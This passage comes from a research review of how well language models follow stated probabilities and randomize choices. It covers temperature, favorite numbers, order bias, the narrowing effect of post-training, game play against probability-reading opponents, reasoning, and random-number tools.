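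Even if temperature had no upper limit, no single setting would work for every target. The five-option target would need a temperature of at least 56, while a 50/30/20 target, where the score gap was 3.75, would need about 7. Temperatures this high would also make most replies invalid. No finite temperature can produce an even split between two tokens with different scores.

Tests at high temperatures agree with this calculation:

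- Yang and Zhang raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from its default of 1 to the maximum of 2, and the step hardly changed.
- Gemma 4 chose the likelier letter in all 23,040 of its immediate answers to unequal probabilities in Foster's test, at six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. At 2, a fifth of its replies were invalid.
- Gu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 10 on uniform and bell-shaped distributions. The results still failed statistical tests, and the models increasingly failed to put their answers in the required format.
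- At a temperature of 2, 10% to 15% of GPT-4o mini's replies in Coronado-Blázquez's study contained nonsense after the number.

Raising the temperature does help a model whose scores are closer together. In Foster's test, Qwen3.8's average error fell from 17.6 percentage points at a temperature of 0.25 to 9.1 at 1, then rose to 9.5 at 1.25. At 1.25, it chose the less likely letter 19.8% of the time across the unequal targets, close to the correct average of 17.3%. But the overall share was close only because its errors at individual targets, which still averaged more than 9 points, partly canceled out. At 1.5, about 14% of its replies were invalid.

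### Favorite numbers

The same narrowing appears when a prompt asks for a random value without listing any probabilities. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for several kinds, 200 times each:

- For a whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of replies.
- From 1 to 10, it gave 7 in 97%.
- For a coin flip, it gave heads in 85%.
- For a letter of the alphabet, it gave G in 47%.
- For a decimal between 0 and 1, every answer fell between 0.27 and 0.76.

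An opponent who had seen these results could guess the model's "random" number from 1 to 100 more than three times out of four.

When the prompt banned GPT-4o's most common answer, another took its place. With 42 ruled out, the model never gave it, but it gave 37 in 52% of replies. With 7 ruled out, it gave 3 in 71%. The narrowing therefore doesn't come only from one famous number, such as 42 from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

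The most common answer differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls, Llama 3.3 70B answered 53 in 89% of calls, and Gemini 3 Flash answered 42 in 91%. DeepSeek V3.2's most common answer was 1, at 33%. GPT-5.4's answers were again the most varied, and its most common answer, 73, made up only 11% of them. It used 59 of the 100 numbers, while 200 fair draws would use about 87 on average.

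Coronado-Blázquez made 75,600 such requests to six models in seven languages and found that the language of the prompt also changed which numbers the models chose. Coronado-Blázquez attributes the favorites to human habits in the training text, and Gu and colleagues also suspect that 7 and 42 are common there. This explanation fits the differences between languages, but it accounts less well for choices that depend on an option's position in the prompt.

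### Order and labels

Gu and colleagues asked models to choose uniformly from left, right, up, down and fire. The models favored "up". When the order was up, down, left, right and fire, they favored "left" and "right". The third option was "up" in the first list and "left" in the second, so position mattered more than the word. Gemini models had a similar bias when asked to write a multiple-choice question with four answers. They tended to make C the correct one, so a student who noticed could guess well without knowing the subject.

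The words themselves also influence a model's choice. To separate this effect from that of position, Yang and Zhang listed each of 11 word pairs in both orders. They picked one word from each pair and asked for it with probability 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the picked words in 75.5% of replies when they came first and in 62.6% when they came second. It strongly favored "sun" over "moon", while Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored "moon". Qwen 3 mostly chose whichever word came first. Every model except Qwen 3 favored "1" over "0".

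These biases can be strong, but in two-option prompts they mainly matter when both options are meant to be equally likely. When the requested probability fell from 50% to 49%, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped giving the chosen words, including "sun" when it was listed first. Gemma 4 showed the same pattern in Foster's test. At 50%, it chose the named letter in 53% of replies when the prompt listed it first and in 97% when it came second, but the order made no difference at any other probability. Nemotron is an exception. When told to choose the named letter 1% of the time, it did so in 37.5% of replies if the letter came first and in 73.8% if it came second.

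Jang and colleagues used this sensitivity in their survey experiment. For each call, they randomly varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the placement of the respondent's description. The average distance from the real results fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Random changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. But the extra variety came from the researchers' random choice of prompt, so the method doesn't show that the model can make the draw itself.

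### From coin flips to other distributions

A choice between two letters might be an unusually bad case, so two groups tested a wider range of distributions. Gu and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models and two Gemini models for digits from 0 to 9, decimals between 0 and 1, and numbers from a bell curve, collecting 1,024 separate answers for each distribution.

They then ran goodness-of-fit tests, which calculate how likely a correct sampler would be to miss the target by at least as much as the model did. This probability is the p-value, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as a failure. The highest p-value, from Gemini 3.0 Pro on the bell curve, was about 2 × 10⁻⁴². Larger or newer models also failed.

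A tiny p-value shows that an error is real but doesn't measure its size, because with 1,024 answers even a moderate bias can produce a tiny p-value. Token probabilities give a better idea of the size. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B put 97% of its probability on two of the ten digits, and OLMo3-7B-Think put 69% on the digit 3. The base versions of both models were much closer to uniform.

*UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 448 tasks. In some, the model has to draw one sample from a named distribution. In others, it reads about a situation, such as a quality check on six parts that each have a small chance of failing, and gives one possible number of failures. In the rest, it gives a possible output of a program that uses random numbers, randomly shuffles a short list, or gives a possible outcome of an unpredictable process, such as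 two programs racing to finish first.

Each model does each task 100 times in separate calls. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the model's 100 answers with 10,000 samples from the true distribution. The test finds the largest difference between the two sets in the share of values at or below any given value. The model passes a task if the p-value is at least 0.0001, and its score, called KS@100, is the percentage of tasks it passes.

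This is a lenient standard. By the usual approximation, a model fails only if the largest difference exceeds about 22 percentage points, so a model that answered 90/10 when the target was 70/30 would normally pass. Sampling from the true distribution passes every task.

With reasoning switched off, no model scored above 40%, and most scored between 0% and 20%. GPT-5.4 scored 15.18% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.7%, both below the far smaller Qwen-3.5-2B, which scored 17.67%. Nemotron-3-Super-120B was consistently among the best. When Abaskohi and colleagues set reasoning to its highest level, scores rose somewhat, but this did not solve the problem.

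The overall score mixes two abilities, because many tasks require the model to work out the distribution before drawing from it. Tasks that embedded the distribution in program code were among the hardest, and a model could fail them at either step. The shuffling task tests the draw more directly, since the prompt explicitly specifies a uniform shuffle of at most five items. The scoring is also lenient, since only the first item counts. Even so, several models with good overall scores got 0% on this task.

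## How training narrows or restores a model's randomness

A chat model goes through two phases of training. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model, which can only continue text. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checks approve of.

Pretraining discourages a model from putting all its probability on one continuation. For each token of the training text, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If some context continues with A 70% of the time and with B 30%, a model that gives A the probability p pays on average

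−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p is 0.7. A base model therefore learns to reproduce the frequencies in its training text. But that training alone doesn't teach it to follow a probability stated in a prompt. Some developers release both the base model and the finished one, so researchers can measure what post-training changes.

### The same models before and after

Jang and colleagues compared the two versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The targets were equal chances for the numbers 1 to 5, a fair coin, a 70/30 split, and two unequal distributions over five options. Each version gave 200 answers per target. The table shows the average total variation distance from the target.

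| | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were also imperfect samplers, with distances of 0.30 or more on both unequal five-option targets. Tuning did improve Llama's result on the 70/30 target, where its distance fell from 0.15 to 0.02, but the tuned Mistral and Qwen models both scored 0.30 there, the distance that comes from always answering A.

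In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) made a similar comparison without sampling answers. Ansari calculated the probability of each whole number by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that spell it and the probability that the model stops there. Without the stopping probability, the figure for "1" would include cases where the model goes on to write "17".

In all 15 pairs of small open models, the tuned version was further from uniform when the prompt asked for a random integer between 1 and 30. The distance from uniform rose least in SmolLM2-1.7B, from 0.145 to 0.260, and most in Gemma 3 4B, from 0.135 to 0.966, just below the maximum of 0.967. The tuned Gemma model gave 17 with a probability above 99.9%. A common sampler setting that discards unlikely tokens typically added only 0.035 to the distance, so most of the bias was in the models' own probabilities.

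Ansari's results also complicate the idea that favorite numbers come straight from the training text. Gemma's base version chose 17 slightly less often than a uniform draw would. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B did prefer 17, at 18%, but after tuning it answered 15 with 99.3% probability and almost never 17. When choosing between 1 and 100, base models gave the multiples of 10 roughly their fair share, while tuned models almost never chose them. Base models already chose the two endpoints less often than other numbers, and tuned models practically never did. Someone guessing a tuned model's number could therefore rule out 1 and every multiple of 10 before seeing any of its choices.

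Gu and colleagues found a similar contrast when they measured digit probabilities with reasoning switched off. Qwen3-8B was about 0.77 from uniform, compared with 0.12 for its base version, and OLMo3-7B-Think was 0.65 from uniform, compared with 0.11 for its base version. These models normally reason before they answer, so the comparison doesn't measure their usual behavior, and Gu and colleagues conclude only that post-training may amplify the bias.

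The evidence from Abaskohi and colleagues is harder to interpret. They write that instruction tuning slightly raised the pass rates of three small models on their benchmark of random draws, but other scores in the paper imply that it lowered them for at least two of the models. Qwen3.5-2B passed 17% of the text and code tasks as a base model and 13% after tuning, and Llama 3.2 1B passed 11% before and at most 7% after. They also note that base models sometimes give values that the target distribution rules out. Tuning made these errors rarer but often reduced variety.

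### Which part of training does it

OLMo-2 is useful here because its developers released a version from every stage of training. Jang and colleagues tested four of these versions on the same five targets.

| Version of OLMo-2 7B | What the stage adds | Average distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| Base | | 0.236 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitating example answers to instructions | 0.321 |
| Direct preference optimization | Favoring the better of two answers | 0.411 |
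| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Rewards for answers that a program can check | 0.442 |

The distance rose at every stage. Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization account for 0.175 of the total rise of 0.206, and reinforcement learning for the remaining 0.031. Because each stage builds on the one before, these figures don't show what any stage would do alone. Reinforcement learning isn't necessary for the effect, though. Public descriptions of Mistral's post-training mention only supervised fine-tuning, and Mistral's answers narrowed more than Llama's.

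Jang and colleagues also tested whether any long period of extra training would have the same effect. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, which starts from the same base model as the tuned Qwen2.5 but continues pretraining on trillions more tokens instead of learning to follow instructions. Its average distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203 and much better than the instruction-tuned version's 0.540.

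Another possible explanation is the prompt. The base models saw three worked examples before each question, because they don't reliably follow bare instructions, while the tuned models saw none. Jang and colleagues removed this difference by giving every version the same examples and changing only the weights:

weights used = base weights + α × (tuned weights − base weights)

An α of 0 gives the base model, and an α of 1 gives the tuned model. Values in between apply part of the change from tuning, and 1.25 exaggerates it.

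| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base to supervised fine-tuning | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, base to instruction-tuned | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

Applying more of the weight change always made sampling worse, apart from a tiny dip for OLMo-2 at 0.25. The tuned Qwen model scored 0.459 with the worked examples and 0.540 in its usual chat format. The prompt therefore explains some of the gap between the versions, but most of it comes from the weights. This is the best evidence that post-training causes the narrowing, though it covers only two models with about 7 billion weights each.

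### Games against an opponent who sees the probabilities

West and Potts measured how much the narrowing hurts play. They compared the Llama 3.1 base model, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion weights, with four post-trained versions. One was Meta's Llama-Instruct. The other three came from an open recipe called Tulu 3: one with supervised fine-tuning, one with preference optimization, and one with the full recipe, which also includes reinforcement learning.

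Each version played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors. Before every round, the opponent read the model's probabilities for the three moves and countered the most likely one. The models also played hide-and-seek, choosing one of seven hiding places while the opponent searched the most likely one. A hider who picks every place equally often will escape six times out of seven.

The table gives the percentage of rounds that each version won and lost. The remaining rounds of rock-paper-scissors were ties.

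| | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform play | 33 / 33 | 33 / 33 | 86 / 14 | 86 / 14 |
| Base | 26.3 / 47.9 | 34.4 / 49.4 | 66.9 / 33.1 | 75.5 / 24.5 |
| Tulu, supervised | 26.0 / 51.4 | 26.4 / 47.7 | 40.9 / 59.1 | 53.1 / 46.9 |
| Tulu, preference | 23.2 / 58.1 | 21.2 / 55.2 | 25.0 / 75.0 | 34.9 / 65.1 |
| Tulu, full | 21.3 / 61.4 | 22.3 / 55.9 | 22.4 / 77.6 | 33.2 / 66.8 |
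| Llama-Instruct | 20.9 / 57.8 | 17.0 / 67.1 | 43.5 / 56.5 | 31.0 / 69.0 |

The base model had the best balance of wins and losses in both games and at both sizes, but it was still quite predictable. A model loses a round of rock-paper-scissors exactly when it plays its most likely move, so its loss rate equals the average probability of that move. The base models' loss rate was nearly one half, compared with one third for uniformly random play. The larger base model lost a net 0.15 points a round, and the larger Llama-Instruct lost 0.50.

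The gap between the base model and the supervised version was small in rock-paper-scissors but large in hide-and-seek. Llama-Instruct did worse at 70 billion weights than at 8 billion in both games, so a larger model isn't automatically less predictable. When West and Potts asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, the answers from every version, including the base model, were also further from uniform at the larger size.

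Post-trained models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people are. The base models did not consistently show this pattern.

A real opponent would have to estimate the probabilities that the experiment's opponent could read, and would usually win less. But an opponent with the same information could do better than the one in the experiment, because countering the most likely move isn't always the best response. Against a player who chooses rock 40% of the time, scissors 39% and paper 21%, the experiment's opponent would play paper and gain an average of 0.01 points a round, while playing rock would gain 0.18.

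### Training a model to sample

If training can narrow a model's choices, it might also widen them. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, using twelve post-trained models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS families, with 0.6 to 27 billion weights. The training set had 1,988 prompts, each a request for exactly one random number from a named distribution with stated parameters. The prompts covered 24 families of distributions. The researchers froze the original weights and trained a small set of added ones.

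One study compared two ways of training a model to match a target distribution. The first calculates the right probability for every next token and trains the model to match it. Suppose the model should answer 10, 17 or 20 with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and each digit is a token. The first token should then be "1" half the time, and after a "1" the next token should be "7" with probability 60%. The second method draws answers from the target distribution and trains the model to imitate them, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but with fresh draws each time a prompt comes up. The two methods worked about equally well, though the second used roughly ten times as many training steps.

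Baldelli and colleagues then tested the models on twelve families of distributions not in the training set. These included a yes-or-no draw with a stated probability and a choice among six outcomes with listed probabilities, the kinds of draw a mixed strategy needs. To measure the error, they sorted each model's answers and calculated how far they lay, on average, from where correct draws would fall. The typical error fell by a factor of two to four, both on the new families and on new parameters for the old ones. Rewording the prompt did not undo the gain. Even with the best temperature chosen separately for each prompt after the fact, only one original model, the smallest Qwen3, beat both of its trained versions.

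The training also affected requests that name no distribution, such as asking for a random city. Over 100 requests, only 5.8% of Gemma 3 27B's answers were distinct before training on next-token probabilities, compared with 40.1% afterward. This rate rose clearly for eight of the twelve models but fell for both Llama models and the smallest Qwen3. More variety doesn't mean the probabilities are correct, and these requests have no agreed target to compare with.

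In multiple-choice questions, the correct answer should appear equally often in each of the four positions. Next-token training brought GPT-OSS-20B closer to this even spread, reducing its distance from 0.166 to 0.061, but moved Llama 3.2 3B further away, from 0.066 to 0.187. The same training made seven models less likely to produce a usable question. Baldelli and colleagues tested no games, so it is unknown whether a model trained this way would use its better sampling against an opponent without being prompted to draw at random.

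Despite this improvement, most of the models did worse on a set of short standard tests after the training. GPT-OSS-20B's overall score dropped from 0.463 to 0.332 with next-token training, though Qwen3-14B's rose from 0.682 to 0.719. Scores fell most on arithmetic word problems. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on bare numbers, without any reasoning, taught the models to write shorter answers, but they did not test this. The models mostly predicted ordinary text about as well as before or better, so the training did not simply flatten their probabilities everywhere.

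### Does rewarding one right answer cause the narrowing?

Jang and colleagues propose that rewards for single answers favor models that repeat themselves. Suppose that answer A earns a reward of a and answer B a reward of b. A model that gives A with probability p earns on average

p × a + (1 − p) × b

Expected reward is linear in p, the probability of answering A, so unless the two answers have equal rewards, the model maximizes it by always giving the answer with the higher reward. A grader who sees one answer at a time cannot tell a model that follows a 70/30 split from one that always says A.

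A reward for single answers can't be the whole explanation. The arithmetic is sound, and the rise in OLMo-2's distance during preference optimization and reinforcement learning fits it. But the largest rises came before reinforcement learning, and supervised fine-tuning uses no reward, only the same logarithmic penalty as pretraining, which favors matching the frequencies in the data.

The training data may explain the rest of the narrowing. If each instruction comes with only one example answer, a model matches the data best by putting all its probability on that answer. Baldelli and colleagues' results make this explanation plausible, because their models improved under the ordinary supervised penalty once each prompt came with many different draws. But this is an inference from separate experiments. A direct test would train one model on a single answer per prompt and a copy of it on varied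 answers to the same prompts.

Neither account explains why one model settles on 15 and another on 17. It is also unclear whether a model has to lose variety as it improves at other things. West and Potts found that versions with higher scores on a popular leaderboard tended to do worse on their randomness tasks, and they raise the possibility of a basic trade-off. But that correlation comes from a few versions of one model family, and Qwen3-14B improved in both sampling and general test scores, which suggests that the trade-off isn't inevitable.

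Jang and colleagues suggest changing post-training to penalize a model when its probabilities differ from those in the instruction, and to reward groups of answers instead of single ones, but they tested neither change.

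## Whether reasoning before answering helps

Most of the comparisons between base and post-trained models measured answers given without any reasoning first. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, chance can affect the answer at many more points than when it replies with a single letter. In principle, a model could use the chance variation at one of these points to randomize without a tool.

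### Many texts, one answer

When a model reasons before answering, its probability of answering A is an average over the reasoning texts it might write. Most of those texts determine the answer before they end, so the probability is roughly the share of texts that lead to A. For the model to answer A 70% of the time and B otherwise, about 30% of the texts have to lead to B.

Ordinary reasoning doesn't produce that split. Two texts can differ in every sentence and still both end in A because A is the more likely option. A model that picks evenly between two phrasings at 20 points in its reasoning can write more than a million different texts, but its choice is completely predictable if they all end in A.

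Reasoning can randomize the answer properly only if it includes a step whose result varies with the right probabilities and the answer depends on that result. A prompt can specify such a step, for instance by telling the model to write a random string and compute its choice from it. Otherwise, the model has to generate one unprompted.

### Prescribed probabilities with reasoning on and off

Foster gave the three downloadable models the same nine target probabilities, from 1% to 99%, with reasoning on and off, and kept the weights and the temperature of 1 the same. The table shows each model's average error over the nine targets and how often it chose the less likely letter when the two probabilities were unequal.

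| | Average error, off | Average error, on | Less likely letter, off | Less likely letter, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct draws | 1.3 points | 1.3 points | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3.8 | 9.1 | 18.4 | 14.7% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 | 18.2 | 17.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 29.8 | 18.7 | 37.8% | 1.2% |

(Correct draws also show a small error because 480 replies per target never match the probabilities exactly.)

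Reasoning doubled Qwen3.8's error, barely changed Gemma 4's and cut Nemotron's by more than a third, but with reasoning all three models almost always gave the likelier letter. Always giving the likelier letter misses the target by 1, 10, 25 and 33.3 points at the four probabilities below one half, and by the same amounts at the four above it. A model that did this but split its answers evenly at the 50% target would have an average error of 15.4 points across the nine targets. The rest of each model's error comes almost entirely from the 50% target, where Gemma 4 chose the letter named in the instruction 70% of the time, Qwen3.8 77% and Nemotron 90%.

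Whether reasoning helped depended on how well the model did without it. Qwen3.8 had been the best sampler of the three, so reasoning could worsen its results the most. Nemotron's immediate answers had an average error slightly above the 29 points that tossing a fair coin for every target would give. Always choosing the more likely letter reduced Nemotron's error but made it much more predictable.

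The three commercial models, which Foster ran only with reasoning on, also almost always gave the likelier letter when the probabilities were unequal. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in all 960 of their replies, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6. Gemini had the lowest average error of the six models, 15.5 points, because it chose the named letter 51% of the time when the target was 50%. But that 51% averages 35% when the prompt listed the letter first and 67% when it listed the letter second.

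### Imaginary coins

Foster searched the models' reasoning for certain phrases and found wording for the outcome of an imaginary draw, such as the side on which a coin landed, in 64.5% of Gemma 4's replies and 82.2% of Nemotron's. Yet Gemma 4 chose the likelier letter in all 3,840 of its replies when the letters had unequal probabilities.

Some replies stated that the model could not produce a random outcome. Phrases to that effect appeared in 88.1% of Nemotron's replies, 67.7% of Qwen3.8's and 45% of Haiku's. Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because the sampler was drawing tokens at random the whole time. But the models did not turn those draws into a choice with the right probabilities. (A phrase search counts mentions, and for the commercial models it covered only a summary of the reasoning and the visible reply.)

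An older experiment shows how randomizing can fail when a model generates the random number in its own text. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to state the cumulative probabilities, draw a number u between 0 and 1, and choose the option whose interval contained u. With a target of 70% A and 30% B, A covers 0 to 0.7 and B covers the rest. In 200 replies, GPT-4o's values of u ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so none fell in B's interval. Their standard deviation was 0.059, compared with 0.289 for uniform draws. The total variation distance from the target stayed at 0.30, the distance that always answering A would produce.

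The procedure was correct, but its input, u, was not random. The procedure reduced the average distance over five targets only from 0.52 to 0.48. The values of u were more spread out on some of the other targets, but statistical tests rejected a uniform distribution on all five.

Another prompt told GPT-4o to identify the options, simulate a draw mentally and reply with only the result. It lowered the average distance to 0.43, the best result of any prompt that asked GPT-4o for one answer at a time. About three-quarters of the improvement came from the fair coin, where the distance fell from 0.475 to 0.11. The distance didn't change on the 70/30 target. Because the prompt told the model to carry out the steps silently, it doesn't test whether written reasoning helps.

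### Working out the mix and then picking one action

Reasoning can help more in a game because the prompt doesn't give the probabilities. The next table compares the two modes in Foster's asymmetric matching pennies at k = 8, where Row's prize for matching on Top is eight times the base prize. It also shows how often two replies to the same prompt agreed, which measures how predictable the model is to an opponent who has seen the prompt. If a model chooses an action with probability p, two replies agree with probability p² + (1 − p)².

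| | Row: Top | Row: agreement | Column: Left | Column: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 78% |
| Qwen3.8, immediate | 65.3% | 60% | 52.4% | 55% |
| Qwen3.8, reasoning | 99.4% | 99% | 1.6% | 97% |
| Gemma 4, immediate | 97.2% | 98% | 28.5% | 84% |
| Gemma 4, reasoning | 99.7% | 99% | 14.7% | 75% |
| Nemotron 3.5, immediate | 55.4% | 54% | 53.7% | 55% |
| Nemotron 3.5, reasoning | 96.9% | 94% | 46.9% | 87% |

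Reasoning moved Qwen3.8 and Nemotron away from equilibrium when they played as Row. Without reasoning, each doubling of the prize raised the share of Top by about 8 percentage points for Qwen3.8 and 2 for Nemotron, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero in Foster's tests. With reasoning, the rise was about 24 points for both. These two models therefore showed the humanlike pull toward the larger prize only when they reasoned, while Gemma 4 showed it with or without reasoning.

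The Column results are more favorable to reasoning. Column should rarely play Left at k = 8, and both Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 played it less often when they reasoned. But Qwen3.8 went too far and almost never played Left. Gemma 4's reasoning included arguments for both Left and Right, which brought its share of Left close to the correct one at k = 8, though not at k = 4. Its reasoning texts did not all lead to the same answer, so some of the variation between them affected its choices.

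Reasoning also changed which irrelevant details affected Nemotron's choices. When choosing between the letters W and Z, it picked W 25.9% of the time without reasoning and 47.5% with it, so its preference for Z nearly disappeared. But with reasoning it picked the first-listed action more often, in 81.9% of game replies, up from 49.9%.

The texts show that the models usually understood the game. Foster's reading sample included 48 replies from Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and Haiku. In all 48, the model worked out an equilibrium mix, and in 45 it stated its own probabilities correctly. In every reply, it then gave a reason for choosing one action instead of randomizing.

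As Row, Qwen3.8 compared the two actions' regrets, meaning the most that each could earn below the other. With the $800 prize, Top earns at most $100 less than Bottom, when Column plays Right, while Bottom can earn $700 less than Top, when Column plays Left. All six of Qwen3.8's Row replies therefore favored Top, and five added that Top earns more on average if Column is equally likely to play Left or Right. In three of its six Row replies, Gemma 4 predicted that Column would play Left more often than the equilibrium probability of 1/k, in which case Top earns more on average. The other three noted that both actions earn at least $100 but Top can earn more.

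Playing as Column, Qwen3.8 chose Right in all six replies because Right has the larger probability in the equilibrium mix. Haiku and Gemma 4 gave the same argument for Right. All three models treated "play Right 87.5% of the time" as advice to play Right, the same mistake the models made with prescribed probabilities.

In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. A player following a mixed strategy also has to pick one action, but uses a coin to choose it.

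The mistake is easy to make because the prompt describes a one-time decision, and any single choice is defensible against an equilibrium opponent. But nearly every copy of the model makes the same choice for the same reason. An opponent who knows this can respond to it, even when meeting a particular copy for the first time.

This habit is clearest at k = 2, where a player has no reason to prefer either action. At the $100 base prize, the word "arbitrary" or a variant appeared in 98.5% of Qwen3.8's Row replies and 96.5% of Nemotron's, yet both models nearly always chose the first-listed action.

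Words for a coin, a die or a random draw appeared in 62% of Nemotron's game replies at the $100 prize, 41% of Qwen3.8's and 26% of Gemma 4's. So at least some of the time, the models mentioned randomizing but didn't carry it out.

### Where reasoning seems to help

In other tests, reasoning made answers more varied. When Gu and colleagues switched off reasoning and asked a Qwen3 model for a uniformly random number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 every time. Its bias was weaker with reasoning on, although the Qwen3 models still did not match the target distribution.

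This is compatible with Foster's results. A model that always answers 42 can't become less varied, so reasoning could only help. And when every number should be equally likely, there is no likeliest option for the texts to settle on. But that explanation is incomplete. At Foster's 50% target, reasoning moved only Gemma 4 closer to an even split, and only slightly (from 75% to 70% for the named letter). It moved Qwen3.8 and Nemotron further away.

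The length of the reasoning may matter too. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) asked the reasoning model s1.1-32B for random whole numbers from 0 to 127 while controlling how long it reasoned. The answers became more evenly distributed as the reasoning grew from 512 to 30,000 tokens. The target distribution here also gave every option an equal chance, so the result doesn't show that longer reasoning would help with an uneven split such as 70/30.

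The same study allows a comparison between reasoning models and ordinary ones. Misaki and Akiba mainly studied a prompt that tells a model to write a random string and derive its answer from it, but they first measured each model's performance without that instruction. They tested three reasoning models (OpenAI's o4-mini on its high setting, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1) and two models without long reasoning (GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3). Each model gave 1,000 answers per target, in ten batches of 100.

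They measured the error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If pᵢ is the model's frequency for option i, qᵢ is the target probability and mᵢ is the average of the two, the divergence is

½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / mᵢ)

The score is 0 when the frequencies match the target exactly. The table shows the score multiplied by 1,000. The first row shows the score, calculated from the formula, for giving the same answer every time, using the most likely option where there is one.

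| | 50/50 | 30/70 | Three equal options | 10/20/70 | One option at 36%, eight at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same answer | 216 | 117 | 318 | 117 | 300 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 117 | 61 | 113 | 290 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6 | 111 | 136 | 117 | 297 |
| o4-mini | 3 | 86 | 67 | 116 | 62 |
| QwQ-32B | 2 | 110 | 105 | 109 | 261 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36 | 70 | 106 | 50 | 138 |
| Random-number generator | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 14 |

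The reasoning models did better on most of the unequal targets, but usually not by much. On the 30/70 target, GPT-4o's score means it answered tails in all 1,000 replies. DeepSeek-R1 had the best score on that target, 70, but this corresponds to answering heads only about 4% of the time instead of 30%. The largest improvement was on the nine-option target, where o4-mini scored 62 and GPT-4o scored 290. QwQ-32B, also a reasoning model, improved much less there, and its average over all five targets is almost the same as GPT-4o's.

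DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are the most informative pair because DeepSeek built both on the same base model. R1 came closer than V3 to four of the five targets, even though Misaki and Akiba ran it at a lower temperature (0.6, compared with 1 for V3). The exception was the fair coin, where V3 was close to an even split and R1's score corresponds to a split of roughly three to one.

### Reasoning, training to reason and general ability

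A reasoning model can differ from an ordinary one in three ways that affect these scores: it writes reasoning before the answer, it was trained to do so, and it may be more capable overall. Comparing o4-mini with GPT-4o doesn't separate these differences. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, but R1 was trained differently and also reasoned during the test.

To isolate the effect of reasoning, a test must keep the model's weights fixed. In Foster's tests, reasoning made draws with unequal probabilities almost completely predictable. Gu and colleagues found that reasoning reduced the bias of a model asked to choose with equal probabilities. Scores on Abaskohi and colleagues' benchmark also rose somewhat at the highest reasoning level. Reasoning can therefore add variety, but it hasn't reliably produced the right probabilities.

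None of these studies isolated the effect of training a model to reason. That would require training two copies of one base model, only one of them to reason, and comparing their immediate answers. The closest evidence comes from OLMo-2, whose reinforcement-learning stage increased its distance from the target by only 0.031. However, that stage rewarded correct answers to checkable problems in general.

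So far, greater general ability has not made models good at randomizing. With reasoning on, the commercial models Foster tested followed prescribed probabilities no better than a model that always gives the more likely letter. The larger and newer models that Gu and colleagues tested also failed.

The strongest current models could still behave differently. Foster tested Haiku and Gemini Flash, which are Anthropic's and Google's smaller, cheaper tiers, and GPT-6 Luna, but not Anthropic's Sonnet or Opus, Google's Pro or the top of the GPT-6 range. Luna ran at medium reasoning effort, and Haiku and Flash at their default levels, so it is unknown whether more effort would change their choices.

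## Supplying randomness: random-number tools and strings the model writes

When a model can call a random-number tool, the tool supplies the randomness, and the model only has to decide on the probabilities, request a number and apply a rule to it. If the tool returns a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, the model can play Top 30% of the time by choosing it whenever the number is below 0.3.

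Foster offered such a tool to all six models, both with prescribed probabilities and in asymmetric matching pennies. In an extra paragraph of the prompt, Foster told each model that it could request up to four random numbers if it found them useful and that it would decide how to use them, but gave no advice about probabilities or thresholds. The models reasoned before answering, as they had in the runs without the tool.

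### Prescribed probabilities with a tool

When the prompt stated the probabilities, the three commercial models and Gemma 4 requested a random number for every decision, and Qwen3.8 and Nemotron did so for more than 99%. The table shows the average error over the nine target probabilities, in percentage points. The last column gives the error that correct draws would produce by chance, which is larger for the commercial models because they gave fewer replies.

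| | Without tool | With tool | Correct draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

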